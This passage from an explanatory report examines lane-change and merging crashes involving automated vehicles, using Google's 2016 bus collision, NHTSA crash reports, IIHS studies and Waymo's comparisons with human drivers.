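The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. A planner that forecast a constant speed for the bus would probably have waited, so the collision shows the danger of counting on others to yield. Google did not say whether the forecast depended on the car's own planned movement, so the planner may have been interaction-aware or may have used a fixed forecast that the bus would slow down.

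A bus also needs more room to yield than a car does, because its driver has standing passengers to consider. The closing speed was about 5.8 metres per second. A driver who takes a second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s² closes about 11 metres of the gap before the speeds match, compared with about 17 metres when braking at only 1.5 m/s².

Google's engineers replayed the collision and thousands of variations in simulation, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In the merging game described earlier, this lowers the probability $p$ for large vehicles. The company accepted some responsibility because there would have been no collision if its car had stayed where it was. Only a few weeks earlier, Google had programmed its cars to keep to the kerb before a right turn to avoid annoying the drivers behind them, which created a new need to merge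 back.

By then the project's cars had driven 1.45 million miles in autonomous mode and been in 18 accidents. Fortune (2016) reported that Google had not been at fault in any accident before this one. A single collision can show how a forecast fails, but estimating how often this happens takes many more reports.

### Who hits whom

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Wiacek (2026) analysed the reports from July 2021 to June 2025 for the agency in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. Of 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 31% were rear-end crashes and 21% were angle or sideswipe crashes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. The other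 vehicle struck the automated one in 97% of the rear-end crashes and 94% of the same-direction sideswipes.

These percentages do not show which vehicle changed lanes, because an automated car counts as struck even if it was changing lanes when another vehicle hit its side. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) uses the same data and lists what the struck cars were doing before same-direction sideswipes in which the automation was still on at impact.

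| Automated car's movement before the sideswipe | No safety driver | Safety driver present |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 43% | 24% |
| Picking up a passenger | 24% | 0% |
| Going straight | 18% | 48% |
| Parked | 10% | 0% |
| Changing lanes | 3% | 10% |
| Turning right | 1% | 7% |
| Other | 3% | 10% |

About ten of the struck cars were therefore changing lanes, seven of them without a safety driver. That is less than 1% of all the light-vehicle crashes in four years. In another nine same-direction sideswipes, the automated car struck the other vehicle while its system was on, but the agency's slides do not list the automated car's movements. Even if all nine happened during lane changes, the total would be 19, or 1.3% of the crashes. These counts exclude 31 sideswipes in which the safety driver had taken over or the system was off at impact.

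The sideswipe category also includes crashes unrelated to lane-change policies. Two of Espeland's sample reports describe a passing vehicle hitting a door that a robotaxi passenger had just opened. Better warnings to passengers could therefore reduce sideswipes without any change in how the cars merge.

Some lane-change crashes may be reported as rear-end crashes, because the lag driver can run into the back of an ego vehicle that has just cut in. Wiacek found that 78% of the driverless cars struck from behind had already stopped, as had 68% of those with a safety driver, so those crashes are unlikely to involve an ordinary cut-in at speed. Another 13% and 15%, respectively, were travelling at a steady lower speed than the vehicle behind, which is consistent with a slow cut-in. These slower cars account for about 57 crashes, but the slides do not show how many followed a lane change.

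Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a more selective count in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They read the written accounts of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159. Many of the others were too minor, which matters because companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often report nothing.

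Fifteen of the 159 crashes were same-direction sideswipes, and Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to one of them. Another 53 were front-to-rear crashes. The automated vehicle ran into another vehicle in three of these but was, or may have been, the main contributor in seven, so in at least four it may have caused the crash without striking another vehicle. A sudden stop or a cut-in could do that, but the published tables do not distinguish between them.

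The federal data also include two minor sideswipes, in April and May 2023, in which both vehicles belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Teoh and colleagues mention them as an example of a record-keeping problem and do not describe how the cars were moving. The collisions may have been caused by identical policies competing for the same space, as in the theory section's example of two vehicles and one gap, but the description would fit a parked car and a passing one equally well.

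### Waymo and human drivers

These counts cannot show whether automated cars are safer than human drivers, because most companies do not publish how far their cars drive. Waymo does, and its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. For each type of crash, Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

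The company's "lateral" category is the closest to lane changes. On its web page, the company marks the differences below as statistically significant but does not give confidence intervals by crash type. The intervals in the last column come from a standard calculation for small counts, which treats the expected number as exact.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
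|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral, with an injury | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Lateral, with an airbag deployed | 23 | 3 | 87% | 62–97% |
| Front-to-rear, with an injury | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Front-to-rear, with an airbag deployed | 57 | 34 | 41% | 17–59% |

The fall in lateral crashes is too large to be chance. One of the main assumptions is that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury figures to account for them. Without that correction, the expected number of lateral injury crashes would be about 46, and the reduction would still be 74%.

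Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method, using about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Waymo cars had 0.18 reportable sideswipes per million miles, compared with 0.77 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.45). The Waymo rate is based on nine crashes, three of them with vehicles travelling in the opposite direction. The researchers also had to judge from partly redacted accounts which Waymo crashes were serious enough to include, though they included every "maybe".

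Neither comparison isolates the effect of the lane-change policy. A Waymo car that never changed lanes would also have few lateral crashes, and nobody has published how many lane changes the fleet makes per mile. The figures include crashes in which a human driver drifted into a Waymo car, so quick evasive braking would lower them too. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it is not the same as driving as well as a person can.

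Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nobody touched the ego vehicle, such as when it cuts in and the lag driver swerves into a third car. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data on human drivers do not list vehicles that nobody touched. The exclusion is fair because it applies to both sides, but it means that neither figure covers crashes that a driver causes only by forcing others to react. The Standing General Order requires companies to report a crash if their vehicle allegedly contributed to it, so the federal records may contain some of these cases.

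### Little evidence yet from motorways

Waymo opened motorway rides to the public in November 2025, starting in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its safety comparison still covers only surface streets, because the company considers its motorway mileage too small. Teoh and colleagues also excluded motorways, because driverless Waymo cars did not use them during the study period.

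The results from city streets may not apply to motorways. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in that study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. At such speeds, a car has more time to recover from a wrong forecast than on a motorway.

Crash rates for human drivers, at least, are available for comparison with automated vehicles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* gives separate rates for motorways and surface streets, by crash severity and type, using police and mileage data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas.

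A useful comparison will need a lot of driving. On surface streets, Waymo's human benchmark amounts to about one lateral injury crash per 4 million miles. If the motorway rate were the same, human drivers would average 2.5 such crashes in 10 million miles, and a fleet that was no safer would still have an 8% chance of having none. Having no such crashes over that distance would therefore be weak evidence about lane changes.

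### Systems that change lanes under supervision

Many private cars can now change lanes by themselves while the driver remains responsible. Their crash records therefore reflect both the software and the driver. An attentive driver can cancel a bad lane change before anyone else notices, but an inattentive one may let it continue because the system has usually been right.

The Standing General Order covers these driver-assistance systems too. *Driving with Influence* examined 657 crash records involving driver assistance and 715 involving automated driving systems. The vehicles' actions before the crash and the type of collision were among the features that best separated the two groups. These counts are not enough to rank the two kinds of system by safety, because there is no national requirement to report mileage and people use driver assistance on different roads from those where robotaxis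 operate.

In 2019, the American magazine *Consumer Reports* tested a version of Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot that could change lanes without the driver's confirmation. Its testers found that the car cut in too closely ahead of others and had trouble with vehicles approaching quickly from behind. It hesitated to merge in heavy traffic, and when it did merge, it often braked immediately afterwards to open a gap to the vehicle in front.

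That last habit is particularly difficult for a lag driver, and the UN formula for safe gaps does not account for it. The test also shows that one system can be both too hesitant and too abrupt. Tesla has since replaced much of the software, so the findings are not evidence about its current cars.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas equipped with the company's Full Self-Driving software, which still requires supervision. The agency cited reports of cars running red lights and entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic, including during lane changes. A car could make these errors with signals and road layout even if it predicted other drivers' reactions well, so the reports it cited offer little evidence about non-reactive prediction.

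The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety introduced ratings of partial automation in 2024 that require the driver to start or confirm every automated lane change. None of the first 14 systems tested earned a good overall rating. The ratings mostly assess whether a system keeps its driver attentive, and they do not measure how well it chooses a gap in traffic.

### Too cautious or too assertive

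A car that waits too long to merge rarely generates a crash report, because a delay without a collision is not reported. Wiacek lists reasons why automated cars had stopped or slowed before another vehicle hit them from behind, such as red lights, traffic jams and giving way to cross traffic. The list has no separate entry for waiting to merge, so any stalled merges are counted under other reasons.

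Blocked lanes are better documented when they affect many people at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic signals and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars could treat such junctions as four-way stops, but some had sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and these piled up. A fleet that requests help with merges could create similar queues, but this incident involved uncertainty about signals and is not evidence that Waymo's does.

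If excessive caution were causing many crashes, one would expect automated cars to be hit from behind unusually often. Rear-end crashes make up a large share of the reports, but that share can be large because other crashes are rare. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo cars were struck from behind in two-vehicle crashes 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers (ratio 0.60, interval 0.35 to 1.03). Waymo cars are therefore probably hit from behind no more often per mile than human drivers, and may well be hit less often.

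In Waymo's own figures, too, front-to-rear crashes fell by less than any other type for which the company reports a significant reduction. An automated car can almost eliminate crashes in which it runs into somebody else (Teoh and colleagues found two in 50 million miles), but it has less control over a driver approaching from behind. Waymo notes that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its cars after it has stopped in the road, but they exclude the delay the stopped car causes and any crash between other vehicles trying to get around it.

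Late in 2025, a senior product manager at Waymo told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company had been making its cars more assertive, which it considered necessary in busy cities such as San Francisco. In the merging game, a more assertive car merges at a lower estimated probability that the other driver will yield. Lowering this threshold can be an improvement if it was too high or if better forecasts have made the car's estimates more reliable, but it is otherwise dangerous.

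The effect of such a change would barely show in published crash data. Waymo pools the data from all its software versions, so the newest version's record is mixed with millions of miles driven by older ones. An earlier edition of the same page covered 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. Subtracting its figures from the current ones gives a rough picture of the following three months, in which Waymo covered 50.7 million miles.

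| Lateral crashes | Up to March 2026 | Up to June 2026 | Added in three months | Added human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an injury | 11 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| With an airbag deployed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The quarter looks very good on the injury figures but mediocre on the airbag figures. If the risk of an airbag crash had stayed constant throughout, there would be about a 9% chance that at least two of the three airbag crashes fell in those last three months. Neither row is evidence of a change, and corrections to older data may explain part of the differences.

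### Why few crashes reveal the planner's forecast

Google's statement about the bus is unusual because it includes what the car predicted before the crash. The federal reports record speeds, damage, injuries and a short account of events, but not what the automated vehicle predicted the other driver would do. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the accounts, and companies had removed some entirely. After a collision during a merge, outsiders can't tell whether the planner assumed that the lag vehicle would hold its speed, predicted that it would brake, or failed to detect it.

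Crash reports therefore cannot show how many collisions result from non-reactive prediction, and they reveal even less about whether a policy learned alone or with others. A low crash rate would not show that Waymo's cars model other drivers well, because the cars combine forecasts with long-range sensors and many other safeguards, any of which could compensate for a weak model.

For test drives, California requires companies to report disengagements, in which the automation hands over control or the test driver takes it. These reports can add some detail, such as a bad merge that the test driver stopped in time. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), the U.S. Department of Transportation set out to classify causes from these reports and combine the classification with state and federal crash data. But the reports cover a shrinking part of the problem,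 since cars without a safety driver accounted for 89% of the light-vehicle crashes that Wiacek counted for the first half of 2025.

Companies also publish incomplete information about their designs. Google's 2016 account shows that its software already predicted whether other drivers would yield, and that engineers adjusted these predictions by type of vehicle. Waymo researchers later contributed to Tolstaya and colleagues' work on forecasts that depend on the ego vehicle's future path. This is good evidence that the company has studied interaction-aware forecasting, but a research paper does not show which model runs in its robotaxis. Mobileye has published the RSS rules, which do not include an estimate of how willing a particular driver is to yield.

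At a public presentation in 2022, Tesla gave one of the more explicit descriptions of an interaction-aware planner for a single ego vehicle. The planner considered several ways the car and nearby road users might resolve a conflict, such as going first or giving way, and compared the resulting trajectories. Tesla has since moved to a neural network that turns camera images into driving actions. Outsiders cannot tell from that description whether the network predicts how the driver behind in the target lane will react.
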